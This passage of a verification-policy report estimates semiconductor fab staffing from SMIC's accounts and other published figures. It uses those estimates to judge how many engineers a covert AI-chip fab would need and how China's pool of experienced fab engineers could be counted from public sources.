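SMIC's figures for the two years fit this better than they fit a constant ratio. At the 2024 ratio of 45.7, SMIC would have needed about 21,500 people for its capacity at the end of 2025, but it had 19,952. Its capacity had grown by 12 percent and its staff by less than 4 percent.

The per-wafer term is the extra staff divided by the extra capacity:

v = (19,952 − 19,260) / (471 − 421) ≈ 14

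So SMIC added about 14 people for each additional thousand wafer starts per month, a third of its average ratio. Because the 2024 headcount is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 16. Using 14, the part of SMIC's staff that doesn't depend on capacity is 19,952 − 14 × 471, or about 13,400.

That number covers the whole company. To get something closer to a single fab, one can first subtract the 3,839 people in research, sales and support, which leaves about 9,500, and then divide by the nine manufacturing subsidiaries that SMIC names in its report. The result is about 1,060 production staff per site, so

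N ≈ 1,060 + 14C

For a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, this formula gives about 1,340 production staff and the simple ratio of 34.2 gives 680. At 100,000 wafers, the formula gives 2,460 and the ratio gives 3,420. The two agree at about 52,000 wafers, SMIC's average per subsidiary. The choice of method therefore matters most for small fabs, including the kind that a state might hide.

This is a weak fit, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Some of SMIC's subsidiaries may also run more than one fab, which would make the fixed crew of each fab smaller. The biggest problem is probably that a company can expand for a year or two by adding machines to buildings that already have a full crew, but over a longer period it has to open new fabs, each with its own fixed crew. In the long run, extra capacity therefore requires more than 14 staff per thousand wafers. If the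 per-wafer term were 25 instead, the same totals would imply a fixed crew of about 480 per site. A verifier with access to a dozen fabs of different sizes could settle this quickly by plotting staff against capacity.

### Published estimates for American fabs

Analysts in the United States studied fab staffing mostly because the government was about to subsidise new fabs and needed to know who would work in them. To estimate the effect of subsidies under the CHIPS for America Act, Hunt assumed that each fab making logic chips (processors) would employ 3,000 people and a DRAM fab 6,000. On these assumptions, eight new fabs (four for advanced logic, three for older logic and one for DRAM) would employ 27,000 people. Hunt took the per-fab figures from a 2020 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's American lobby, and supports them with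 the example of GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer whose fab in Malta, New York, created 3,500 jobs.

Hunt's figure of 3,000 employees per fab is somewhat higher than SMIC's average of about 2,200 per manufacturing subsidiary, which includes research and support staff. Comparing employees per thousand wafers started each month is harder because Hunt does not give a capacity for the typical fab. If it starts 70,000 wafers a month, its ratio is about the same as SMIC's, but if it starts 35,000, the ratio is 86, or twice SMIC's. Hunt uses the same 3,000 for advanced and older logic fabs, although the advanced ones do more work on each wafer, so the figure is best treated as a round number for planning.

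*Reshoring Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that each fab needs hundreds of skilled workers and in some cases more than a thousand. That fits the other figures reasonably well. If engineers make up a third to a half of Hunt's 3,000, there would be 1,000 to 1,500 of them, and the same share of the production staff at SMIC's average subsidiary would be 600 to 900.

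McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024) implies a much larger ratio, but its job estimate covers building the fabs as well as staffing them, and construction workers leave when the building is finished. The report estimates 107,000 full-time jobs for 2.9 million wafers of new annual capacity at announced American fabs. That capacity is about 242,000 wafers a month, so the ratio would be 443 jobs per thousand monthly wafers if they are all 12-inch wafers. At this rate SMIC would need 209,000 people for the output it produces with 20,000.

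### From staff back to capacity

The Malta fab, which has 3,500 jobs, is an example of what an inspector could learn from a headcount alone. GlobalFoundries makes 12 and 14 nm chips there. These take more steps than most of SMIC's products, so it makes sense to include a case where each wafer needs twice as much work.

| Assumption about staffing | Capacity that 3,500 people could support (wafer starts per month) |
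|---|---|
| SMIC's overall ratio (42.4) | 83,000 |
| Twice SMIC's overall ratio (84.8) | 41,000 |
| Fixed crew of 1,060, plus 14 per thousand wafers | 174,000 |
| Fixed crew of 1,060, plus 28 per thousand wafers | 87,000 |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest. It is the least believable, because it assumes a fab could keep growing for years while adding as few staff, relative to its growth, as SMIC did in one year. Without it, the figures still range from 41,000 to 87,000.

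This range is too wide to catch a state that lends engineers to a secret site. If Malta has between 1,170 and 1,750 engineers, 500 of them could work full-time elsewhere and still leave a number that looks normal for the fab's capacity. The check would catch only a large mismatch, such as 3,500 people at a fab that declares 5,000 wafers a month. Inspectors could do better by comparing a fab with its own past. If a fab made 40,000 wafers a month with 3,000 people last year and now makes the same number with 3,500, its operator should have a good explanation.

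Estimating wafer output from staff numbers adds another error. According to SMIC's annual report, its average capacity in 2025 was roughly 1 million 8-inch equivalents a month and it used 93.5 percent of that, which implies about 11.3 million wafers over the year. It shipped 9.7 million. The difference is equivalent to 58,000 12-inch wafers a month, as much as a good-sized fab makes. A verifier shouldn't treat this gap alone as evidence of cheating, because wafers take months to get through the plant, engineers use some for tests and development, and a company may count busy machines and shipped wafers on different bases.

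### Correcting for automation

Automation lowers the number of people a fab needs, so a ratio measured a few years ago may overstate the staff of a fab that opens today. Recent software can do some of the engineers' work, such as monitoring a machine's sensors for signs of a fault, adjusting a recipe after each batch, and sorting pictures of defects by likely cause. In the earlier example of the process engineer whose lines had come out slightly too wide, a control program might make the correction before she arrived at work. She would still have to deal with faults the program didn't recognise.

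The evidence on how much automation reduces the number of workers a fab needs is poor. CSET's *The Chipmakers* (2020) predicted that demand for highly skilled staff would remain high despite automation, but it came out before the recent advances in AI. CSIS describes fabs as highly automated but estimates that each needs hundreds of skilled workers. Neither gives a rate of decline.

SMIC's figures at least give a rough limit on the effect of automation. Its overall ratio fell from 45.7 to 42.4 during 2025, a drop of about 7 percent. Automation may have caused part of this drop, but spreading a fixed crew over more wafers would have the same effect, and that explains the whole drop under the formula above. Shipments per employee rose by 17 percent, but more than half of that rise came from SMIC's machines being busier, as their average use went from 85.5 to 93.5 percent of capacity.

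A reasonable correction is to multiply the staffing estimate by a factor a:

N = a(F + vC)

For figures measured at the end of 2025, the automation factor a would be 1 if automation had no effect on staffing over the following year, and 0.93 if it reduced staffing by about 7%, the full amount that SMIC's ratio fell in 2025. A fab that needed 2,000 people at the end of 2025 would then need between 1,860 and 2,000 a year later. The lower figure is safer to use when looking for a hidden fab, because overestimating its staff would lead the verifier to dismiss gaps that are large enough to matter. The true number could be lower still, since data from 2025 don't reflect the AI tools that fabs adopted in 2026.

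Older estimates need a larger allowance for falling staffing. If staffing had fallen by 7 percent every year since 2020, Hunt's 3,000-person logic fab would need only about 1,900 people by 2026. There is no evidence of such a steady fall, so 1,900 is better used as a stress test than a forecast.

The correction for engineers is probably smaller than the correction for total staff. Suppose a fab has 3,000 workers, of whom 1,000 are engineers, and new machinery replaces 500 operators. Total staff falls by 17 percent, but the fab still needs all 1,000 engineers, and perhaps a few more to look after the new machinery. This could change if software takes over much of the work of diagnosing faults, so a verifier would have to recount the engineers at declared fabs each year.

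## The smallest hidden workforce that would matter

A verifier first has to decide how much secret computing power would be a problem. It can then estimate how many wafers a secret fab would need to start processing to supply that much, and from that, how many people would be needed to run the fab.

### How much secret computing power would matter

Scher and colleagues make the strictest proposal. They would limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100e and have governments make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100e, so any working AI chip fab would matter, however small its workforce. But they also discuss a staged version, in which the limits would tighten as intelligence services got better at finding chips. They cite as a precedent the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A verifier could likewise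 begin with the smallest fab it has a fair chance of finding.

Plan A tolerates much more. The AI Futures Project estimates with 80 percent confidence that a Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so that range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In one branch, China's covert project has 500,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group calculates that a state that hid 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

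In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a critic asked why governments couldn't go further than Plan A and destroy the fabs and many of the existing chips. A defender of the plan replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have so many more, but might be enough to matter in a world that had dismantled its chip supply. By 2040, a covert project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

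The critic was less worried because he thought spies would probably uncover such a project, and even a successful one would have few robots or data centres to take over. He also pointed out that chips wear out, perhaps after about five years, so a covert project would shrink unless it could replace them. This last argument holds only if there is no secret fab. A fab that made 100,000 H100e a year could keep about 500,000 in service indefinitely.

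Smuggling can supply similar amounts without a hidden factory. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. In the first, it took the nearly 300,000 H100e of allegedly diverted or missing chips in indictments and press reports, then scaled up that figure on the assumption that most smuggling goes unnoticed. In the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which are reasonably close given how little is known about the share of smuggling that goes undetected.

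About 480,000 of the smuggled H100e arrived in 2025, nearly five times the yearly output of the smaller fab considered here. A state would be unlikely to build a secret fab while it could still buy that many chips abroad, but a fab becomes attractive once an agreement has closed off the other ways to get chips.

An undeclared fab would also undermine a check on hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, starts from 20.2 million AI chips produced, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. It estimates that investigators would trace much of the rest, leaving about a million, and uses this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The 20.2 million would not include chips from an undeclared fab, so a hidden cluster could exceed that limit.

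Hidden production of 100,000 H100e a year could matter under a strict ban, and 1 million a year would begin to matter under something like Plan A.

### From computing power to wafers

The number of wafers a fab must start each month is

W = H / (12 × n × h × p)

H is the computing power wanted per year, in H100e. n is the number of good chips per wafer, h is the computing power of each, and p is the packaging yield, the share of chips that still work after a plant has joined them to their memory.

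The best real example of what a state could make without EUV machines is Huawei's Ascend series, which SMIC manufactures on its 7 nm-class processes. Each recent Ascend chip combines two dies, the rectangles of silicon that a fab cuts from a wafer. Epoch AI reports that the dies in the 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, measure about 665 square millimetres each, and those in the newer 950 about 400. It thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield, because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

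Smaller dies help because a single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, yield falls exponentially with area:

Y = e^(−dA)

Here d is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die area. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that SMIC's 7 nm process had a yield of only about 30 percent, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*. If that figure applies to the 910C's dies, d is about 0.18, and the 950's smaller dies would have a yield of about 48 percent on the same process.

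About 143 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a 300 mm wafer. At a yield of 48 percent, 69 of them work, enough for 34 chips. Suppose that packaging ruins a quarter of these. Huawei rates the 950 at about half the speed of an H100 for 8-bit arithmetic, the measure on which Epoch bases its H100e, so each wafer ends up supplying about 12.9 H100e. For 100,000 H100e a year, the fab needs

W = 100,000 / (12 × 12.9) ≈ 650 wafers a month

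A 910C is faster, at roughly 0.8 H100e, but only about 80 of its dies fit on a wafer. With the same losses from defects and packaging, a wafer of them supplies 7.2 H100e. Huawei's change of design would therefore increase the computing power from each wafer by almost 80 percent.

The packaging yield of 75 percent is an assumption. Morgan Stanley's die yield of 30 percent could be too low, because SMIC has had time to improve since the estimate. It could also be too high for Ascend dies, because it may describe SMIC's 7 nm output in general, including phone processors, which are much smaller and easier to make. The high case below therefore puts the 910C's yield at 20 percent.

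| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Ascend 950 | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 143 | 143 | 80 |
| Die yield | 60% | 48% | 20% |
| Packaging yield | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| H100e per chip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| H100e per wafer | 19.3 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Wafers a month for 100,000 H100e a year | 430 | 650 | 1,740 |
| Wafers a month for 1 million H100e a year | 4,300 | 6,500 | 17,400 |

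SMIC doesn't publish its capacity for advanced chips, and outside estimates disagree. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The newspaper Nikkei put China's total for 7 nm and 5 nm chips at less than 20,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. The same article cites a UBS estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 for all chips at 28 nm and below, which fits Nikkei's figure better than SemiAnalysis's.

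In the central case, a fab making 100,000 H100e a year would need the equivalent of 1.4 percent of that capacity if the total is 45,000 wafers a month, or about 3 percent if it is 20,000. A fab making 1 million would need 14 to 33 percent. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies a year with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. This is consistent with the figure of 45,000, since at 24 good 910C dies per wafer, a million dies a year would take about 3,500 wafers a month, or 8 percent of the total.

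The smaller fab would make so few wafers that a state might prefer to divert them from a declared fab. SMIC's customers would probably notice if a third of its advanced output disappeared, since *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a queue for it, but they might not notice the loss of 1.4 percent. Inspectors would have to detect a diversion that small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes putting inspectors and cameras in declared fabs, auditing their inventories and interviewing their employees, which it rates as highly feasible within a year. It also considers a covert chip supply chain very difficult to build, and suggests that international rules with whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect one.

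### From wafers to people

SMIC's accounts gave two versions of the staffing formula N = F + vC. One had a fixed crew of 1,060 production staff per site and 14 more for each thousand wafers a month. The other had a crew of 480 and 25 more per thousand. Both averages include many simple chips, so the estimates here double the per-wafer term for a fab that makes only advanced ones. The low case uses the smaller crew, the high case the larger one, and the central case the midpoints, which are 770 and 39:

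N = 770 + 39 × 0.65 ≈ 800 people for 100,000 H100e a year

N = 770 + 39 × 6.5 ≈ 1,020 people for 1 million H100e a year

As at SMIC, between a third and a half of the production staff would be engineers, and perhaps three-quarters of those would be experienced.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production staff, 100,000 H100e a year | 500 | 800 | 1,110 |
| Of whom experienced engineers | 125 | 250 | 415 |
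| Production staff, 1 million H100e a year | 700 | 1,020 | 1,550 |
| Of whom experienced engineers | 175 | 320 | 580 |

In the central case, ten times the output takes only about 30 percent more people, because nearly everyone in a small fab belongs to a fixed crew that is needed at any level of output. A search that could find the 250 experienced engineers at the smaller fab would also find the larger one, so the verifier can start looking before deciding how much hidden computing power is dangerous. A state that has hidden 250 engineers would also have a strong reason to give them more machines.

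Yield has little effect on the number of people needed. If the hidden fab's yield were half the central figure, it would need 1,300 wafers a month instead of 650, but only about 25 more staff. A state short of good engineers could therefore tolerate bad yields and compensate with more machines and silicon. But with too few people who understand the process, the yield of a large die could fall close to zero.

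The size of the fixed crew is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from sites that start about 52,000 wafers a month on average, and a fab that starts 650 might need far fewer people. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips, had several hundred employees when it started its pilot line in Hokkaido in 2025, before it had sold any chips. That is nearer to the low case than the central one, although Rapidus was still hiring and some of its employees worked in offices. It had also sent about 150 engineers to IBM's research centre in Albany, New York, to learn the process. The low case has a similar number of experienced engineers, 125.

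### Who could not be replaced

Most of the 800 people would be fairly easy to recruit. Technicians from a solar panel factory or a display plant already know how to work in a cleanroom and follow a maintenance procedure. The people who run the water, gas and power systems could come from a chemical plant. The state could also train new graduates on site.

A hidden fab couldn't replace the people who know what to do when the written procedure fails. Suppose the fab has eight groups of machines: lithography, etching, deposition, ion implantation, heat treatment, polishing, cleaning and measurement. Each group needs a process expert and an equipment expert on duty. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, so the 16 posts take about 80. Another 20 or 30 would work on yield and on how the steps fit together, for a total of 100 to 110.

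A secret fab could run with fewer experts if they worked days and were on call at night. With two people per post instead of five, it would need about 32, plus the yield group. The fab would stop more often and recover more slowly, but it might still make chips. A national count could not detect a group that small, so the verifier would have to look for particular people.

China has already hidden such specialists, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). Former ASML engineers worked there under fake names and built a prototype EUV machine, using parts from older ASML machines. A count based on past employment would still include these engineers under their real names, but the fake names would make it harder to find out where they work now.

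### Memory, packaging and repairs

Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight stacks each. Matching 100,000 H100e would take 125,000 910Cs, which would need a million stacks. In September 2025, they expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026. The smaller hidden fab would use half of that expected output, and the larger one would need five times as much as CXMT was expected to make.

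Patel and colleagues therefore regard memory, rather than SMIC's capacity, as the main limit on Ascend production. CXMT may have done better than they forecast, but a verifier that watched memory closely still might not need to count processor engineers as accurately.

To make its own memory in secret, the state would need a second hidden fab. If each stack contains eight memory dies, and a wafer supplies 250 dies that end up in working stacks, making a million stacks a year takes about 2,700 wafers a month. The second fab would need its own fixed crew, and the central formula gives it about 875 staff, including some 270 experienced engineers. This would more than double the hidden workforce. Many of these engineers would have to come from memory makers. CXMT caught up partly by poaching engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Patel and colleagues.

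A state would probably look for an easier way to get the memory. It could try to divert wafers from CXMT, which starts a little over 250,000 a month, so 2,700 is only about 1 percent of its capacity. It could also stockpile memory before the agreement began. After the United States announced controls on this memory in December 2024, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month before they took effect, according to Patel and colleagues. That would supply the smaller fab for seven years. A secret processor fab would be much more practical if the agreement didn't count existing memory.

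Packaging needs fewer people. In the central case, the smaller fab sends about 730 chips a day to be packaged. A line of 100 or 200 people could perhaps handle that, though there seems to be no published figure for a line that small. Few of them would belong to the experienced pool, since packaging is a different trade from running a fab. The Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building the capacity to stack memory, so a state might give the work to a company like them, but the chips would then pass through a plant that inspectors could visit.

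Repairs are a bigger problem for the engineer count. A secret fab can't call a foreign machine maker when an etcher breaks, because the visiting engineer would learn where the fab was. If outside workers normally add a tenth to a fab's staff, the hidden fab would need about 80 more people of its own, most of them experienced equipment engineers. A state with loyal machine makers could borrow their engineers instead. Patel and colleagues describe SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign machines, and say that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of equipment, partly to take apart and copy.

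### The start-up peak

The hidden fab would need the most engineers before it made any useful chips. Engineers have to install and tune each machine, then find out why the first wafers don't work, and this work overlaps with training the permanent staff. If this stage took 50% more experienced engineers than normal running, the smaller fab would need about 375 at its peak. Adding the 80 or so for repairs brings the total to roughly 455, close to the 500 in the invented example.

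The peak could last a long time. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished, packaged Ascend processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At that speed, a new fab running full tests one after another would complete only three in its first two years.

A verifier would have its best chance of detecting a secret fab during this period, but the extra engineers might be on loan. A declared fab could send 125 people away for a year and say they were on a training course. They would return before the secret fab reached full output, so a count in the third year would find only the permanent staff missing.

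### Copying a process or developing one

These estimates assume that the hidden fab copies a process that already works. The state could give it SMIC's recipes, chip layouts and records of past faults. Grunewald and Phenicie note that a company can acquire such explicit knowledge through licences or reverse engineering. To pass on unwritten know-how, the state would have to send people who had run the original process, which would leave gaps in the staff at their old fab.

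Copying works best when the new fab has the same machines as the original. A recipe that specifies the gas flow and power for one company's etcher won't give the same result in another company's, so a fab that used different Chinese-made machines would have to redevelop many of its steps. Controls on machine exports could therefore raise the number of engineers a secret fab needs, even if they didn't stop the state from building it.

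Developing a new process would take many more engineers. SMIC had 2,403 research staff at the end of 2025, and adding even a tenth of that number to a hidden fab's 250 experienced engineers would almost double them. SemiAnalysis also finds that without EUV, each step beyond SMIC's current processes adds cost and risk. A state that wanted chips soon would probably settle for the 7 nm process it already had.

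It might also put the new line beside an old one. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them, so they operate as one fab. American export rules treat the buildings as separate and restrict only one. An undeclared line connected to a declared fab could share the fab's experts, spare parts and repair crews, so it would need almost no fixed crew of its own. The central formula's per-wafer term adds only about 25 people for 650 wafers a month. A national count of engineers could not detect 25 extra people, but inspectors allowed into both buildings could find the line by following the track.

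## Counting a country's chip engineers from public sources

The smaller hidden fab would employ about 250 experienced engineers. To notice that they were missing, a verifier would need an estimate of P, the national pool of such engineers. For China, the closest thing to such a count is a series of reports on how many people work in the chip industry. A verifier could narrow their totals down to experienced engineers.

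### China's talent white papers

CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry, is the main compiler of these "talent white papers". China Electronics News' *集成电路产业需创建新的人才培养范式* (2021) lists CCID's partners on the 2020–21 edition: the China Semiconductor Industry Association, the training company Ambow Education, and an alliance of microelectronics colleges.

The compilers survey employers and colleges, including more than 2,000 chip companies and over 400 educational institutions for the November 2022 edition, according to Cao in *Tech war*. To get a national total, they must also account for companies that didn't answer, which requires knowing how many there are. In *The Training, Education, and Deployment of Semiconductor/IC Talent in China*, testimony for a US congressional commission, Simon (2023) reports nearly 15,000 registered semiconductor firms in 2020 and 106,000 new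 "chip-related" registrations in 2021 alone. Most of the newly registered companies can't have been making chips.

This problem probably affects the count of chip designers most. China has about 3,900 design companies, and 87 percent of them have fewer than 100 employees, according to Wei Shaojun, a vice-chairman of the industry association (quoted in National Business Daily, *中国半导体行业协会魏少军*, 2026). Fabs are large and there are far fewer of them, so a careful surveyor could contact nearly every company that runs one.

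Three editions give these totals:

| Edition | People working in the industry | Forecast need |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 400,000 at the end of 2017 | 720,000 by 2020 |
| 2020–21 | 541,000 "by 2021" | 740,000–760,000 by the end of 2023 |
| 2022 | 570,700 at the end of 2021 | 789,000 by 2024 |

The first row comes from Asia Times (2018), the second from Simon and the third from Cao. The second row is the least certain because Simon worked from Chinese websites, social media and government reports and left out the references. That row's link to the 2020–21 edition is an inference.

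No headcount later than the end of 2021 has been found. In October 2026, Yicai's *芯片人才市场“两头难”* (2026) still cited a shortage of 300,000, a figure that a Shanghai training alliance had quoted from a white paper in May 2024. The article does not identify the white paper's edition, but the figure is close to the shortage of 320,000 in the 2018 edition, so it may be years out of date.

The white papers divide the industry into chip design, manufacturing, and packaging and testing. The 2022 edition forecast that the industry would need 789,000 people, with 325,200 in design and the other 463,800, or 59 percent, in manufacturing, packaging and testing.

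### Why a forecast shortage is not a count

Journalists usually quote the shortage, which is the forecast need minus the current workforce. A verifier should ignore it, because it counts workers the industry doesn't have yet. The forecast need is also hard to test. The 2018 edition said the industry would need 720,000 people by 2020. It had about 541,000 by then, yet it kept growing, and sales rose by 18 percent in 2021. So the 720,000 was closer to a planning target than to the minimum workforce the industry needed to operate.

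Other forecasters don't provide much independent confirmation. JW Insights, a Chinese chip consultancy, estimated that the industry had 720,000 positions in 2020 and was 200,000 people short (依然, *JW Insights' white paper points to a severe shortage of IC talents*). CCID had also forecast exactly 720,000 for that year, so one figure may have come from the other. For 2023, JW Insights put the need at 766,500 people and the gap at 200,000 (Yuan, *The latest JW Insights' Talent Report sheds light on a staggering demand*). Subtracting the gap leaves 566,500 people, slightly fewer than CCID counted two years earlier. The industry almost certainly hadn't shrunk, so subtracting one group's gap from its forecast is a poor way to estimate a headcount.

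A third estimate, from the chip design company Arm China and Beyond Consulting, is much lower. It put the supply of workers in 2022 at 164,300 and the need at 199,300, according to JW Insights' *Digitimes Asia*. Survey error couldn't plausibly explain a difference of 400,000 from CCID's total, so Arm China and Beyond Consulting presumably counted a narrower group. A verifier would have to find out which group before using either figure.

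The white papers' compilers also have reasons to find a shortage. Two of the four named compilers of the 2020–21 edition represent colleges or sell training. China Electronics News, whose office is in CCID's building, focused its coverage of that edition on too few teachers and too little cooperation from employers. Tsinghua University (清华大学) cites a "severe" shortage of chip talent to explain why it founded a school of integrated circuits. None of this means anyone made up the numbers. But a low count of current workers and a high forecast both make the shortage look worse, so any bias in the count is probably downwards. This is the more dangerous direction for a verifier, because an underestimate of P leaves a hidden workforce out of the balance.

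Other evidence suggests that the shortage is in particular jobs. Wei said in June 2026 that the supply of low- and mid-level staff basically met demand, while high-end staff remained scarce. In Hefei, a chipmaking city in eastern China, the three hardest jobs to fill were hardware engineer, sales engineer and sales manager, according to JW Insights. A shortage of sales managers doesn't help a verifier estimate how many people can run an etcher.

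### From all chip workers to fab engineers

If 59 percent of the 570,700 people at the end of 2021 worked in manufacturing and packaging, the same share as in the forecast for 2024, those two sectors had about 336,000 workers. Simon reports that manufacturing and packaging each account for roughly 28 percent of chip companies, so an even split is a reasonable guess, which puts 168,000 people in manufacturing. But company shares are weak evidence about staff, because the average fab company employs far more people than the average design company, and the same might be true of the average packaging company. The split could easily be 45 to 55 either way.

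The next step is to estimate what share of manufacturing staff are engineers. Hunt's American figures put it between a third and a half, but Chinese company accounts suggest that it could be lower. Li's *JW Insights Report releases latest profile of professionals* covers 135 listed Chinese chip companies, which employed 456,600 people in 2021, including 266,000 in production and 119,200 in technical jobs. Technical staff were therefore 26 percent of the total, but many of them must have been chip designers, because design companies employed 99,000 people. If 70 percent of those 99,000 were technical, only about 50,000 technical staff were left among the other 358,000 employees, or 14 percent. That is probably too low for fabs, because companies like SMIC include engineers in their production staff and packaging plants employ many operators. A low case of 25 percent allows for some of this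 doubt.

The count should include a fab's process, equipment and yield engineers, but not those who run the water and power systems, write factory software, plan production or test finished chips. No source gives the share of fab engineers who belong in the count, and the available job classifications don't help much. China's national occupational standard for integrated-circuit engineers (2021) has a single code with three grades, so a table sorted by that code would count etch engineers and circuit designers together.

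Shenzhen's classification is more detailed. *深圳市半导体与集成电路产业高端紧缺岗位清单*, a 2024 list from the city's human resources bureau, names 45 chip jobs that employers found hard to fill, including digital map engineer. Most are in design or software, and about a dozen have titles connected with processes, devices, equipment or production. These titles can mislead. The "semiconductor chip manufacturing engineer" plans production and tracks customers' orders. The "device and process development expert" tests processes on machines at customers' sites, which sounds like a job at a machine maker. The list has no separate yield engineer, although yield analysis is among the duties of an expert who designs circuits to be testable.

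A verifier would therefore have to classify people by what they do, which requires job descriptions or interviews. The 70 percent figure for the share of fab engineers in the three specialities is a guess made without either, and the low and high cases are 60 and 80 percent.

Shenzhen's list is more useful for deciding who is experienced. Most of its jobs require five years at a leading company or eight years elsewhere, which applicants prove with social insurance, tax or contract records. Inspectors could adopt the same rule and ask for the same records. A chip company's founder gave Yicai a looser standard, saying that it takes three to five years of project work to become a mature engineer. The choice of standard could change the count considerably because the industry has grown so quickly. The central case keeps the three-quarters figure from the hidden-fab estimates.

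The white papers cover only current workers, but the pool also includes former fab engineers who have retired or now work elsewhere. Nobody seems to have counted them, so the 20 percent added for them here is another guess.

| Step (China, end of 2021) | Low | Central | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chip workers | 570,700 | 570,700 | 570,700 | Survey |
| In manufacturing | 151,000 | 168,000 | 185,000 | Forecast shares and numbers of companies |
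| Engineers | 38,000 | 56,000 | 92,000 | American census data and Chinese company accounts |
| Process, equipment and yield engineers | 23,000 | 39,000 | 74,000 | Guess |
| Experienced | 14,000 | 29,000 | 66,000 | Mostly guess |
| With former fab engineers added | 15,000 | 35,000 | 86,000 | Guess |

The high figure is almost six times the low one. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because all five steps are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but it also leaves out any error in the 570,700 figure. Even a 10 percent error in the central figure would be 3,500 engineers, 14 times as many as the smaller hidden fab needs. The count is also five years old, and new graduates have gained experience since then.

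Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating what share of staff are engineers and what share have enough experience. Inspectors could improve both estimates fairly easily if they could see detailed staff lists from a few fabs. The number of former engineers is harder to find, because no current employer has a list of them.

### Engineers who have worked on advanced chips

People who have run a 7 nm process would be especially useful to a secret fab making AI chips. The white papers don't break down their figures by process node, so it is better to start from the factories when counting this group.

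Estimates of China's capacity for its most advanced chips ran from under 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. SMIC's estimated average was 8 to 13 experienced engineers per thousand wafers a month. If advanced wafers take twice the work, the ratio is 16 to 26, and the lines making them would employ 320 to 1,170 experienced engineers.

The count should also include researchers. About 1,400 of SMIC's research staff are 30 or older, and perhaps half of them work on advanced processes, since the company is also developing much older ones. Adding them would bring the total to between about 1,000 and 1,900. That still leaves out people who learned the work at TSMC or Samsung before moving to China, and people who have left the industry, so 1,000 to 3,000 is a sensible range.

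That group is small enough for a verifier to try to list by name. The hidden fab wouldn't need to draw all 250 of its experienced engineers from this group, since someone who has kept etchers running at 28 nm has most of the skills needed at 7 nm. But if 100 came from it, they would be 3 to 10 percent of everyone in China with the relevant experience, and their old colleagues would probably know they had left.

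Recruiters and competitors can sometimes estimate the size of a small speciality directly. An employee of a listed AI chip company told Yicai that only 200 to 300 people in China had the experience to be chief architect of a large AI chip built from several dies, and that leading companies already employed most of them. Architects are designers, so they don't belong in the pool, but a recruiter who specialises in lithography engineers could presumably make a similar estimate. That estimate would be an opinion, so the verifier should ask several recruiters separately and see how far apart their answers are.

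### Checks against companies and cities

Listed companies' accounts are a good check on the national total, because auditors review them and investors can sue over false ones. The 135 listed companies in Li's data had 456,600 employees in 2021, 80 percent of CCID's figure for the whole country. That leaves only 114,000 people for thousands of private design companies, every unlisted chipmaker and all the foreign-owned plants.

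The growth figures also disagree. Li reports that the listed companies' staff grew by 17.5 percent in 2021, or about 68,000 people. CCID's total for the whole industry rose by fewer than 30,000 between its last two counts. Part of the difference must come from definitions. The 135 companies include makers of electronic components, and some have plants abroad or sell products other than chips. Some may also have grown by buying other companies. But if even half of the discrepancy is real, CCID's total is too low by tens of thousands.

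City figures are harder to use. Hefei had 32,000 chip workers at 458 companies in 2023, according to JW Insights, which surveyed workers and interviewed executives. That is 5.6 percent of the national total for 2021, which seems about right for a city that has CXMT and Nexchip but a much smaller design industry than Shanghai.

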